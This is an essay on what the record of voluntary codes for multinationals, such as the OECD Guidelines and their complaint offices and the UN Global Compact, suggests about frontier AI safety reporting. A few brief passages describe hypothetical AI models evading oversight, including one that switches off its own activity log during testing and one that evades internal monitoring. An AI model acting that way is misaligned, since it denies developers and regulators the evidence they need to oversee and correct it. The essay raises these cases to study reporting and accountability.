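# What Voluntary International Codes for Multinationals Predict about Frontier AI Reporting

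## Voluntary codes for multinationals and reports on frontier AI

A multinational company controls operations in more than one country, and no single government has authority over all of them. Since the 1970s, governments, international organisations and industry associations have tried to fill part of that gap by publishing voluntary codes. They ask companies to follow these standards, but there is no legal penalty for refusing or falling short. Many of the codes come with a request that companies report on their own conduct. Developers of the most capable AI systems now receive similar requests, mainly to report on how they test their models and manage the risks. Some codes from the 1970s are still in use, and their long record provides a basis for judging what the new reports will contain.

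### Why codes appeared in the 1970s

The immediate cause was a scandal over the American company ITT, which had interfered in Chilean politics. In 1972 President Salvador Allende denounced the power of such companies before the UN General Assembly. Sauvant (2015), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, places the episode in the context of wider changes. Many former colonies had recently joined the UN, oil exporters had shown in 1973 what joint bargaining could achieve, and nationalisations of foreign firms were at their peak. In 1974 the General Assembly called for an international code of conduct for "transnational corporations", the UN's name for multinationals.

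Developing countries received foreign investment but made almost none themselves, about 2% of the world total in the first half of the 1980s. International rules on company behaviour would therefore apply mainly to other countries' firms. Developing countries were less willing to accept rules on how governments must treat foreign investors, because these would limit a freedom to regulate that many of them had only recently won.

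By contrast, the rich countries where most multinationals had their headquarters mainly wanted to protect their firms abroad against expropriation and unequal treatment. But criticism of multinationals was strong at home too, and trade unions feared that companies able to move production abroad would take jobs with them and weaken collective bargaining. A code would make the firms more acceptable. Business partly supported this. The International Chamber of Commerce had issued its own voluntary guidelines in 1972, and at a world employment conference in 1976 the employers' delegates said that a voluntary code could be helpful. The workers' delegates unsuccessfully asked for a binding one.

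The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich market economies, reached the first agreement between governments on 21 June 1976. As Nisser and Wallace explain in *National Treatment for Multinational Enterprises*, it was a trade in which member governments would treat foreign-owned firms no less favourably than domestic ones and would encourage multinationals to follow voluntary guidelines on disclosure, competition, taxation, employment and other matters. Each government that adheres to these OECD Guidelines must now keep a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints against companies. In November 1977 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions are all represented, adopted a narrower text on labour and social policy, the *Tripartite Declaration of Principles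 Concerning Multinational Enterprises and Social Policy*, which, like the OECD Guidelines, carries no penalties.

Sauvant calls these texts a "pre-emptive strike" against the stricter code then under discussion at the UN. They eased the pressure from the unions and marked the limit of what rich countries would accept for their companies. The unions' own history, TUAC's *Fifty years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026), gives more of the credit to union campaigning, but it also describes the OECD as acting under pressure from developing countries, which were demanding a binding UN code. Both accounts come from participants. Sauvant worked on the UN negotiations as an official, and TUAC is the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD. Their agreement on the sequence of events is more persuasive because they have different reasons to remember the period as they do.

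### The code that the United Nations abandoned

Formal talks on the UN code began in January 1977. The draft covered both how companies should behave and how governments should treat them, and by 1982 negotiators had fully agreed two-thirds of its 71 provisions. Disclosure of information was among the settled topics. Negotiators still disagreed about international law, compensation for nationalised property, how to settle disputes, and whether the code would be binding. The draft had "should" and "shall" side by side in brackets because of that last disagreement. Developing countries wanted binding standards for companies but not for their own treatment of investors.

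Most delegates came to expect a voluntary code. Rich countries could tolerate a code without penalties, but they resisted a standing body to follow up on its application. They feared that such a body, which might examine named firms, would become a tribunal that judged their companies.

Interest in the code then faded. After the debt crisis of 1982, developing countries began to compete for foreign investment, and the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had little enthusiasm for guidelines of any kind. In March 1991 the US government instructed its embassies to lobby for an end to the talks, describing the code as "a relic of another era". The president of the General Assembly reported, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Economic and Social Council* (1992), that the delegations believed "no consensus was possible", and the UN closed the matter in 1993.

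Investors got their side of the bargain through bilateral investment treaties. By Sauvant's count, governments had concluded 371 of these treaties by the end of the 1980s and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. The treaties legally bound host states to protect foreign investors and let investors take disputes to international arbitration. They set no standards for the companies at that time, and the international standards for companies stayed voluntary.

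### Frontier AI developers and what outsiders cannot see

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue.

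Much of the evidence about an AI model exists only inside the company that built it, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant can smell a leak and a union can count the jobs lost when a factory closes. The developer runs most of the tests for dangerous abilities and decides which results to publish. If a model evades its monitoring during internal work, the only traces may be in the company's own logs. Developers also use models internally before release, when the public may not know they exist. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) starts from this imbalance: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so governments have to rely on them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, and need the means to verify what they are told.

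Even a binding law makes only part of this information public. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with their results, when it releases a new frontier model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, and periodic summaries of the risks from models in internal use. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

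### Who asks AI developers to report

A reporting regime is a set of rules on who reports, what they have to answer, who reads and checks the answers, and what happens when answers are missing or wrong. Several such regimes now apply to frontier AI, and they differ considerably in legal force.

In the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts 20 signatories. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary public questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. It had received 24 reports by late November 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps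 companies meet are binding. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the federal government access to models before release.

Three American states have passed binding laws on frontier AI. Only California's is already in force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how it closely tracks the Californian law after amendments the governor signed in March 2026. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, which neither of the other states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

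California's legislators justified mandatory reporting by finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. This is a legislative finding rather than a measurement, though the lawmakers had the voluntary documents available to them.

### How a report can mislead

Companies can usually give readers a false picture without lying. One way is decoupling, a gap between a company's announced policy and its practice. A developer might announce that its safety board must approve every release, then release a model the board never discussed.

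Selective disclosure means reporting favourable facts and leaving out unfavourable ones, so that the report misleads even though every statement in it is true. A developer does this if it publishes the nine tests its model passed and omits the tenth, which it failed. Readers cannot detect the omission from the report alone, because they do not know how many tests the developer ran.

Membership in a code can also be misleading. Adverse selection occurs when a code attracts the companies that gain most from its good reputation, including some that perform worse than outsiders. A manufacturer with a history of spills may join a safety code to reassure its customers, while a cleaner rival sees no need to join. Anyone who treated membership as a sign of safety would then choose the less safe firm.

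People usually propose verification as the remedy, meaning that someone other than a report's author checks its substance. An outside laboratory that reruns a developer's test and compares the scores is verifying the report, while an office that returns a form because question 12 is blank is checking only that the company answered every question. Verification costs money and can embarrass companies, and governments tend to drop it when they negotiate rules. CSIS notes that drafts of both the Californian and the New York law included a duty to use third-party evaluators, which legislators in both states removed. Rich countries similarly resisted a follow-up body in the UN talks.

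### A test for meaningful safety information

A statement in a report counts here as meaningful safety information if it is specific, it could have been unfavourable, an outsider can check it, and it arrives in time to affect a decision.

The following invented sentence, published two weeks before a model's release, would pass the test: "In March a test version of this model switched off its own activity log in 6 of 200 trials; we delayed release by five weeks, and the outside laboratory that repeated the trials has published its results." It gives a month, a behaviour, a rate and a response. The model might have switched off its log in none of the trials or in 60, and the company's good intentions could not have settled the number in advance, so the reader learns something from the result. Readers can check the claim against the laboratory's results, and a customer or regulator has two weeks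 to act before the release.

Another example is the sentence "We conduct rigorous red teaming before every release." Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The developer may well do a lot of it, but the sentence omits what the testers tried and what they found. No company would publish the opposite claim, an outsider has nothing to check, and no decision depends on the sentence, however early it appears. It therefore fails all four conditions. Reporting that consists of such sentences is compliance theatre, because it shows effort and good intent but fails the test.

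Most real statements fall between the two. California's law requires every frontier developer to publish, with each new model, its release date and the languages it supports. Those facts are specific, timely and easy to check, but they do not pass because they could hardly have been unfavourable. The results of a catastrophic-risk assessment could pass if the published summary keeps enough detail. Even a good statement can come too late, and the sentence about the activity log would be much less useful to customers if it were published a year after release.

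The test applies to single statements, so a report may still be selective even if every statement in it passes. It also requires only that an outsider could check a statement, not that anyone has. The outsider may be a government office, so a confidential incident report can be meaningful to the officials who receive it but useless to everyone else.

### Three questions about any code

People who argue over voluntary codes often conflate three questions: whether a code changes what companies do, whether it reveals information that outsiders lacked, and whether it helps people whom a company has harmed. The same code can do well on one of these and badly on another.

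The principles on restrictive business practices that the UN adopted in 1980, for example, may have changed the law under which companies operate. They reveal nothing about individual companies, because the text forbids the bodies that oversee the principles from passing judgement on them. But UN staff used the principles as the basis for a model competition law and for training, and Sauvant credits this work with the creation of competition authorities in developing countries. He acknowledges that the spread of privatisation and the end of central planning also helped, and the contribution of the principles is hard to isolate.

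AI reporting could work in a similar way. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the documents a developer writes for its own staff, which can help it find risks, from the public version, which usually has less detail. Filling in a questionnaire might therefore improve a company's habits while giving readers very little information. A developer could also report a bad test result candidly and release the model anyway, which would inform readers without reducing the risk.

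The weakest promises in the older codes concern help for people who were harmed. By 1994, unions and others had sent the ILO more than 50 requests to interpret its declaration. The ILO took up only a handful, mostly because its other procedures suited the rest better, and an interpretation would have settled only what the text meant, not what anyone was owed. Complaints under the OECD Guidelines can lead to mediation, but the Finnish government states in a plan quoted by Global NAPs that its contact point's findings cannot oblige a company to change its operations or pay compensation. A binding law does not necessarily help injured people either. The Illinois law lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it gives an injured person no right to sue.

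## The OECD Guidelines and their complaint offices

The OECD Guidelines are the only international code of their kind with a government-run complaint procedure. Since 2000, anyone with a legitimate interest in a company's conduct has been able to complain to a National Contact Point, free of charge and without a lawyer. There are now 52 of these offices. The complaints are useful evidence because they contain accounts of companies that the companies did not write.

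### Voluntary for companies, compulsory for governments

The Guidelines apply to companies that operate in or from an adhering country, and they now have chapters on subjects including human rights, the environment, bribery and consumer interests. A central idea is due diligence, which means looking for harm that a company causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business partners, and preventing or reducing it. A clothing brand that owns no factories should still find out whether its suppliers' buildings are safe, and use its influence over the owners to get unsafe ones fixed.

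The 1976 text had no complaint procedure. Governments created the contact points in 1984 to promote the Guidelines and answer enquiries. The 2000 revision gave them the job of helping to resolve disputes about particular companies, according to the OECD's (2016) review of their first 15 years of complaints. In 2011 governments added a human rights chapter, extended due diligence along supply chains and set target times for handling complaints. In 2023 they made periodic peer reviews of the contact points compulsory and gave them a role in supporting government policy. Governments also said they expected the contact points to follow up on agreements and recommendations, according to the OECD's report on 2024, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*.

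Governments chose not to make the Guidelines legally binding on companies. However, a binding decision of the OECD Council requires each government that has adhered to the Guidelines to set up a contact point to promote them, and to provide it with staff and money.

Governments meet this duty unevenly. The 2016 review found that, several years after their creation, some offices still did not appear to be visible, accessible, transparent or accountable, which are the four basic criteria for a contact point. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that three offices still had no procedure for handling complaints in 2025. Staffing ranged from the equivalent of 0.1 to 7 full-time posts per office and averaged 1.79.

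### From filing to follow-up

A complaint begins when someone submits a claim that alleges a company has not observed the Guidelines. The complainant does not have to be a victim, and the harm may have occurred in a country that has not adhered to them. If several contact points could take the case, they agree on which one leads, often the one in the country where the company is headquartered.

The lead office then makes an initial assessment, which it aims to finish within three months. It decides only whether the issues deserve further examination. It considers the complainant's identity and interest in the matter, whether the issue is "material and substantiated", and whether the company's activities are linked to it.

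If the office accepts the complaint, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation, which either side may refuse. The talks are confidential, and the agreements often are too. If the talks fail, the office publishes a final statement, which usually contains recommendations. Some offices also issue a determination, a formal view on whether the company observed the Guidelines. The office may follow up about a year later to see what the company has done.

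The target for a whole case is 12 to 14 months, but cases concluded in 2025 took about 29 months on average, down from 35 the year before. A complaint about Uber took more than four years. An international alliance of app-based drivers filed it with the Dutch office on 6 April 2021, alleging poor due diligence on pay, safety and the blocking of drivers' accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, and the office published its final statement on 21 May 2025.

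A contact point cannot order compensation, fine a company or force anyone to attend mediation. It pressures companies mainly through publicity and, in a few countries, through the government's willingness to withhold favours from those that do not cooperate.

### What the success rates count

Published success rates for these complaints range from 1% to about half. The high figure comes from the OECD's 2016 review, which found that about half of the complaints that offices accepted and concluded between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement, and that about 36% of accepted complaints led the company to change an internal policy. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2020), a 20-year review, found that in any year, no more than 40% of the cases in which an office had offered its help ended in an agreement.

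The low figure comes from OECD Watch, an international network of NGOs that supports complainants. In *Remedy Remains Rare*, Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing and colleagues (2015) reviewed 250 complaints from communities, individuals and NGOs. They looked for four kinds of result: a statement acknowledging wrongdoing (20 cases), a better company policy (20), directly improved conditions for the people harmed (three) and compensation (none). In 11 of the 20 cases with a statement, the statement was the only result.

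| Count | Complaints covered | Initial assessment | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues | 250 from communities, individuals and NGOs, 2001 to May 2015 | 43% rejected | 14% of all complaints had some remedy-related result; 1% directly improved conditions |
| OECD, 15-year review | 366 from all groups, 2000 to 2015 | 30% not accepted | About half of accepted and concluded cases ended in agreement (2011 to 2015) |
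| OECD, 20-year review | More than 500 from all groups, 2000 to 2020 | 36% not accepted (2000 to 2018) | At most 40% of cases with good offices ended in agreement in any year (2011 to 2019) |
| OECD, report on 2024 | 52 closed in the year | 42% not accepted | 7 agreements, or 13% of closed cases |
| OECD, report on 2025 | 56 closed in the year | 46% not accepted | 7 agreements, or 12.5% of closed cases |

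Most of the disagreement over the success rate comes from whether to count rejected complaints. The OECD's two reviews leave them out, while OECD Watch includes them. Suppose that people file 100 complaints, the offices reject 40, and 30 of the remaining 60 end in agreement. The success rate is 50% by the OECD's method and 30% by OECD Watch's.

They also measure different things. An agreement may commit a company to a better policy but leave the people who complained with nothing. Daniel and colleagues left out complaints from trade unions, which TUAC tracks separately. They recorded a complaint against three companies as three entries, whereas the OECD may record it as one.

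The 2016 review found that the OECD's database lacked 49 complaints from 2000 to 2010 that unions and NGOs had recorded. Of the 68 complaints from 2011 to 2015 listed as concluded, 16 had never passed the initial assessment, because the office rejected them or the complainant withdrew. The complaint offices supply the data themselves, so the database has the usual weakness of self-reporting.

OECD Watch campaigns for stronger offices and the OECD promotes its own system, so each has a reason to prefer its method. The count of all complaints is more useful to someone deciding whether to complain, because they cannot know in advance whether the office will accept the case.

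The latest figures are closer to OECD Watch's account. Offices closed 56 cases in 2025, 30 of which they had accepted. They mediated in 40% of the accepted cases (about 12), and a quarter of those mediations (about three) produced an agreement. The OECD counts seven agreements in all, so some must have been reached without mediation. The share of mediated cases ending in agreement was higher in 2023 (73%, or eight of 11) and 2024 (57%, or four of seven), but the numbers are so small that a few cases can change the percentage substantially. The OECD does not publish how often cases lead to remedy.

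Even so, the offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58. Individuals filed 71% of them. The offices accepted 39% of individuals' cases closed that year, the lowest rate for any type of complainant. Offices said they want training on several subjects, including complaints written with AI.

### Three offices and one steel project

POSCO, a South Korean steel company, planned an iron mine and a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha. In October 2012 the Korean contact point received a complaint that the project would displace an estimated 20,000 people. According to the complaint, POSCO had not properly consulted all the affected communities or examined the project's effects on human rights and the environment. Complainants also went to the Dutch and Norwegian offices about investors in POSCO. The Dutch complaint concerned the pension fund ABP and its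 asset manager APG, and the Norwegian one concerned NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

The Korean office rejected the complaint at the initial assessment. It said the issues had no link to POSCO's activities and concerned the actions of the provincial government, which had approved the company's assessments of the project. Daniel and colleagues object that this treats local approval as proof of good conduct. Under the Guidelines, a company should go beyond local law where that law is weaker than the Guidelines, as long as it can do so without breaking the law.

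The Dutch complaint ended in an agreement with the pension fund. In Norway, NBIM refused to cooperate, and the complaint office found in its final statement that NBIM had violated the Guidelines. OECD Watch (2013) called the Dutch agreement a landmark and the Norwegian statement "blistering".

Complaints about the same project led to a rejection, an agreement and a finding of breach. The offices were answering slightly different questions, because the Korean case concerned the company building the plant and the other two concerned investors. But the company with the most control over the project faced the least scrutiny. Daniel and colleagues credit the complaints with setting a precedent for the financial industry, but say they did nothing for the affected communities, who were if anything worse off than before.

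### Why the offices differ

A closer comparison comes from two surveillance companies, Gamma International in Britain and Trovicor in Germany. In February 2013 the same groups complained to both countries' offices that Bahrain's government had used the companies' products against pro-democracy activists. Neither company would confirm whether its products were in use there, and the complainants had no direct proof of a sale. The British office accepted the complaint because the evidence suggested a connection. After mediation failed, it found that Gamma had violated the Guidelines by not taking steps to identify and prevent possible abuses. The German office accepted only the part about Trovicor's human rights policy. It said it was "impossible to determine" whether the company did business with Bahrain, because Trovicor had refused to say.

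The complaint against Gamma included an analysis of malware that the activists had received, while the one against Trovicor relied on statements by employees and by the company's predecessor. Despite this difference in evidence, a company benefits from staying silent under the German approach. The rules do not define "substantiated", and some offices require much stronger evidence than others. In a case about a Canadian-owned mine, the Mexican office dismissed university tests that had found arsenic in the mine's wastewater at five times the safe level for drinking, partly because the tests were "not official". Offices rejected 43 of the 250 complaints in the OECD Watch study for insufficient evidence.

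Independence from the rest of government probably matters too. In 2016, 34 contact points were in economic or finance ministries or departments, where officials may also have to attract investment. When the Korean contact point dismissed a complaint about a gas project in Burma, it adopted the company's response almost word for word.

Daniel and colleagues found that 27 of the 35 complaints with a remedy-related result came from offices with independent experts, balanced representation of outside groups or an oversight board. Some of these offices also received many complaints, so the raw share overstates the difference. The British, Dutch, Norwegian, Belgian and French offices together received 146 complaints and produced 26 of the results, a rate of 18%. The American, German, Canadian, Australian, Korean and Swiss offices received 115 and can account for at most eight results, or 7%. The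 structure of the offices may not explain this whole gap, because governments that set up independent boards may also pay for more staff and better mediators.

The consequences of refusing to take part also vary by country. Canada can withhold trade support from a company that does not engage in good faith. Its office invoked this policy against the mining company Banro, which had missed deadlines and failed to answer requests in a case about former workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Britain's export credit agency considers the British office's reports. By contrast, the American office closed a complaint against the chemical company Innospec after the company declined mediation, although the office had found that the issues deserved further examination. In 2025, only 17% of offices told the officials who decide on government trade support about companies' involvement in complaints.

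Companies' refusal to take part in mediation accounted for 39% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2025, down from 59% in 2024.

An office that issues determinations can still reach a finding when a company refuses to take part. Only seven offices issued any in the three years to 2025. In 2025 they made seven determinations, all finding that the company had not observed the Guidelines. In an earlier British case, the mining group Vedanta refused mediation over a planned bauxite mine on a mountain sacred to local people in Odisha. The British office found that Vedanta had failed to consult them adequately, and the company rejected the finding. Some shareholders then sold their shares, partly because of the determination, and Vedanta later changed some of its policies. But it was an Indian court ruling in 2013 that gave the communities the power to decide on the mine.

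OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* reports that offices accepted the great majority of civil society complaints, but that good outcomes came from a small minority of offices. In the network's view, the other offices gave neither companies nor complainants a real incentive to take part.

### What complaints reveal

The main advantage of complaints as a source of information is that a complainant can raise subjects the company would rather leave out of its own report. In the Uber case, the Dutch office published several unfavourable findings. It found a significant risk that drivers' actual pay fell short of a living wage. It also found that Uber's way of deactivating drivers did not meet the standards for transparency and non-discrimination, given the risks of automated decisions and alleged racial bias, and that drivers had too little say in decisions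 about their work.

Complaints can also expose what a company did not do. The Norwegian telecoms company Telenor raised fears for people whose data its Myanmar subsidiary held when it sold the business, and an NGO complained on behalf of 474 civil society groups. In December 2025 the Norwegian office found that Telenor had not done sufficient human rights due diligence, and recommended that it keep working on support for people at risk because of their digital records.

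Such findings usually come late. The Uber statement appeared more than four years after the complaint, and the Telenor statement almost four and a half. Both do well on every part of the test for meaningful safety information except timing.

Offices have also been reluctant to consider harm that has not yet happened. In a case about a planned coal mine in Bangladesh, expected to displace 40,000 to 130,000 people, the British office declined to examine the mine's likely effects. It looked only at whether the company appeared to have done its own impact assessment properly, and refused to consider evidence from independent experts. It did accept a separate allegation about human rights due diligence, and eventually recommended a new impact assessment.

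Another difficulty is that a company may hold evidence privately, as the Trovicor case showed. Even when a company answers, the public may not learn what it said. The Finnish office based much of its final statement about a Mekong dam on a confidential response, so the complainants could not rebut it.

People who complain can also face reprisals. The OECD's 2020 review cites an OECD Watch estimate that a quarter of the complaints filed by NGOs or communities since 2000 involved reprisals against the complainants or others. In one case, an Indian supplier of the clothing brand G-Star brought a criminal defamation suit against Dutch NGOs that supported the complaint. This risk probably keeps some misconduct from being reported to a complaint office.

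### The case for mediation

Defenders of the contact points argue that a process without penalties can handle disputes that courts cannot. It costs less than a lawsuit, works more easily across borders and can cover companies with only an indirect link to the harm. The strongest example is a complaint against Heineken and its Congolese subsidiary Bralima, which had laid off 168 workers without compensation between 1999 and 2003. Domestic courts had failed to settle the dispute for 16 years. The Dutch contact point held mediation at the Dutch embassy in Uganda, and in 2017 the parties reached an agreement that included money for the workers.

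Pressure can also work after talks fail. The Australian bank ANZ faced a complaint for financing a Cambodian sugar company accused of land seizures and child labour. The complaint produced no agreement at first, but during the follow-up ANZ agreed to pay the affected communities a sum equal to its gross profit from the loan. With these two cases, the 2015 study's finding of no compensation no longer holds for the system as a whole.

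Other companies changed their operations or policies. The Italian oil company ENI agreed to build drainage in a Nigerian area where communities blamed its facilities for chronic flooding. The tyre maker Michelin faced a complaint about a factory in India. The complainants withdrew from the talks, but the French office still published its conclusions and recommendations. Michelin then reported regularly to the office on its progress and made due diligence part of its global policy.

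The OECD chose these examples from a list of 20 notable cases out of more than 500, so they show what the offices can achieve but give little indication of how often they achieve it. In its 2020 review, the OECD acknowledged that no research had assessed whether the outcomes consistently amounted to effective remedy. Follow-up data are also limited. Offices had planned to follow up on 16 of the cases concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the office recorded the parties' views without drawing a conclusion.

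Critics and defenders agree more than they did in 2015. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints concluded* (2026) accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed business practices. OECD Watch now mainly demands binding regulation, because it does not believe that voluntary standards alone will make companies act responsibly.

### AI developers and the 2026 guidance

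No complaint against a frontier AI developer appears to have become public. Contact points received 13 complaints about the information and communication sector in 2025, and the sector's share of all complaints was nearly double its historical level. The OECD says this sector includes companies active in social media and AI, but it names no AI developer in the cases described in its annual report. The nearest precedent is the Uber case, which included findings on automated decisions about drivers.

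Nothing in the rules prevents such a complaint. The Guidelines apply to AI companies as they do to others, and they provide a complaint route, which the Hiroshima reporting framework lacks. A case about an American developer would probably go to the American office, since the home country's office usually leads. Other offices could act on a developer's operations in their own countries, even if its home government has not adhered to the Guidelines. The French office did this with Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer, and found in 2025 that the company had not observed several provisions.

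In February 2026 the OECD published guidance on how due diligence applies to AI. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian contact point, describes the guidance as covering both companies that develop AI and companies that use it, and as taking account of differing national laws. NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a business and human rights centre at a Lisbon university, describes the guidance's opening step, which contains seven practical examples for company policies and sixteen for internal management systems. One example is a commitment to implement the OECD's AI Principles.

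Outsiders would learn as little from a published commitment of that kind as from a promise of rigorous red teaming. The guidance is likely to matter more as a standard for judging complaints. A complainant could compare a developer's conduct with the OECD's recommendations for AI, instead of arguing from general language about due diligence. OECD guidance has had some influence of this kind before. After French mediation over working conditions at a Californian hotel, the asset manager involved considered the OECD's guidance for institutional investors when choosing the hotel's buyer.

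OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting affected people at every step. It also criticises the guidance for not setting out the wide range of harms from AI with worked examples, and for not warning about repressive governments as users. These omissions could make it harder for a complainant to show that the developer should have anticipated a particular harm.

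Complaints against AI developers would be most likely to succeed if they concerned harm that outsiders can document, such as discriminatory decisions or the treatment of workers who label data. A complaint about a dangerous ability that the developer found in private tests, or about a model that had evaded internal monitoring, would face the problems of both the Trovicor and Bangladesh cases, because the evidence would be inside the company and the worst of the harm might not yet have happened. Without a leak, a public incident or a disclosure required by law, the complainant might not know there was anything to complain about.

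## The UN Global Compact: who joins and what changes

The UN Global Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and anti-corruption, and to report each year on what they have done. Unlike the OECD Guidelines, the Compact covers only companies that choose to join. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, and several have tried to measure whether joining changes anything.

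Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact in 1999 and launched it in July 2000, seven years after the UN had given up on its code for transnational corporations. The Compact avoided the old disputes because it was not binding and set up no body to judge companies. John Ruggie, the political scientist who designed it, wanted a forum where companies would describe their good practices and others would copy them. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) quotes the Compact's executive director, Georg Kell, as saying in 2010 that it had kept its entry barrier "intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn.

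### The bargain

A company joins by sending a letter in which its chief executive expresses support for the ten principles. It also pays an annual fee based on its revenue. Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* reports that the maximum fee in 2020 was $20,000, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Thrall names tobacco manufacturers as the only companies that may not join.

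Members get a place on a public UN list, advice, and contact with other members, and they may use the Compact's name and logo with its permission. They have to file a public report every year, the Communication on Progress. The Compact does not check whether these reports are true. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor what members do.

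The UN Global Compact penalises companies that fail to report. Reports are due between 1 April and 31 July. Under the Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025), a company that misses the deadline is marked "non-communicating" on its public profile. If it has still not reported by 31 December, the Compact removes it from the list the next day. The early rules were much looser. Berliner and Prakash note that a new member could at first go four years without filing before the Compact removed it, and that a change in 2009 cut this to two years.

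### Growth and removals

The UN Global Compact reports that 44 companies took part in 2000. It had more than 9,500 participating companies when it published its *2019 UNGC Progress Report* (2019), and more than 23,000 by the end of 2025, according to its review of that year.

Removals have grown as well. In October 2006, the Compact delisted 335 companies that had not reported (UN Global Compact, *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies*, 2006). It dates its formal delisting policy from January 2008, and by October 2009 it had removed 1,005 companies under that policy (Ecotextile News, *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*). In the second half of 2014, it expelled 372 companies, about a tenth of those due to report, while 729 joined (Sustainable Brands, *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*).

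By 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* register contained 20,671 names, nearly as many as there are current member companies. That total overstates how many companies the Compact has removed for failing to report, because it also covers other grounds for delisting and includes non-business members such as NGOs. The Compact appears to have dropped more than 2,300 non-business members at once in November 2016, according to a comparison of two of its monthly bulletins in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants* (Rasche, 2016).

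After the reporting deadline of 31 July 2026, the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* list had 4,715 entries, roughly a fifth of all member companies. An earlier count was 4,941, so some late reports have probably arrived since. Companies can also rejoin after being removed. The Indian network, UN GCNI (2026), added 31 new members in the first quarter of 2026 and readmitted 21 former members.

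### Large and small members

According to the UN Global Compact's *Support Our Impact*, 55% of members are small and medium-sized companies, and only 10% of the Forbes 2000, a ranking of the world's largest listed companies, take part. Most of the multinationals whose power prompted the codes of the 1970s are therefore outside the Compact.

Membership is also uneven between countries. *The Environmental, Social, Governance, and Financial Performance Effects* (Ortas and colleagues, 2015) reports that Spain accounted for 14% of participants and France for 8%. American companies were slow to join, and just over 100 had done so by the end of 2009. The American network had about 1,130 members at the end of 2025, according to Sustainability Online's *More than 170 companies joined the UN Global Compact Network USA*. That is about one for every 20 member companies worldwide, a small share for a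 country with so many multinationals.

Small companies are more likely to leave the Compact. *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (Rasche et al., 2022) analysed 15,853 companies that had joined between 2000 and 2015, including those the Compact had since removed. Small and medium-sized companies left more often than large or publicly traded ones, and late joiners left more often than early ones. Companies in countries with a local Compact network were more likely to stay. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) had also found that the Compact removed small companies more often, and that a company's country made a significant difference. A likely reason small companies leave more often is that a multinational already employs people to write the reports the Compact requires, while a company of 30 people has to give the job to someone with other work.

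### The 2023 questionnaire

Before 2023, companies could write their reports largely as they liked, provided they included a statement of support, a description of practical steps and some measurement of results. The Compact sorted companies into categories such as "GC Active" according to whether their reports met its requirements, as UN Global Compact Network Italy's *Posting the COP on the UN Global Compact web site* explains. A survey of 40 large companies in the Compact's own annual review for 2008 found that their reports dealt more with commitments and management systems than with performance.

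In 2023 the Compact introduced a standard online questionnaire on governance, human rights and labour, the environment, and corruption. Most questions are multiple choice, with answers arranged from least action to most. One asks whether the company has a formal structure, such as a board committee, for overseeing these subjects, and "No formal structure" is an acceptable answer. Other questions ask for figures, which a company must enter if it says it knows them. The UN Global Compact's *Questionnaire Guidebook* (2025) describes the form as a tool to help companies assess and improve their practices, and says the Compact does not rate or rank them on their answers.

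The questionnaire meets the test for meaningful safety information better than a free-form essay does, because its answers can be unfavourable and readers can compare answers to the same question across companies and years. It does less well on the test's other conditions. Companies report on a 12-month period that may have ended up to a year before they file, so some of the facts can be two years old. Nobody verifies the answers. Real Outdoor Food's report (2025) includes an optional question about initiatives the company is proud of, and a notice that the Compact has not independently verified them. The guidebook notes that the European Union's sustainability reporting law does require third-party verification.

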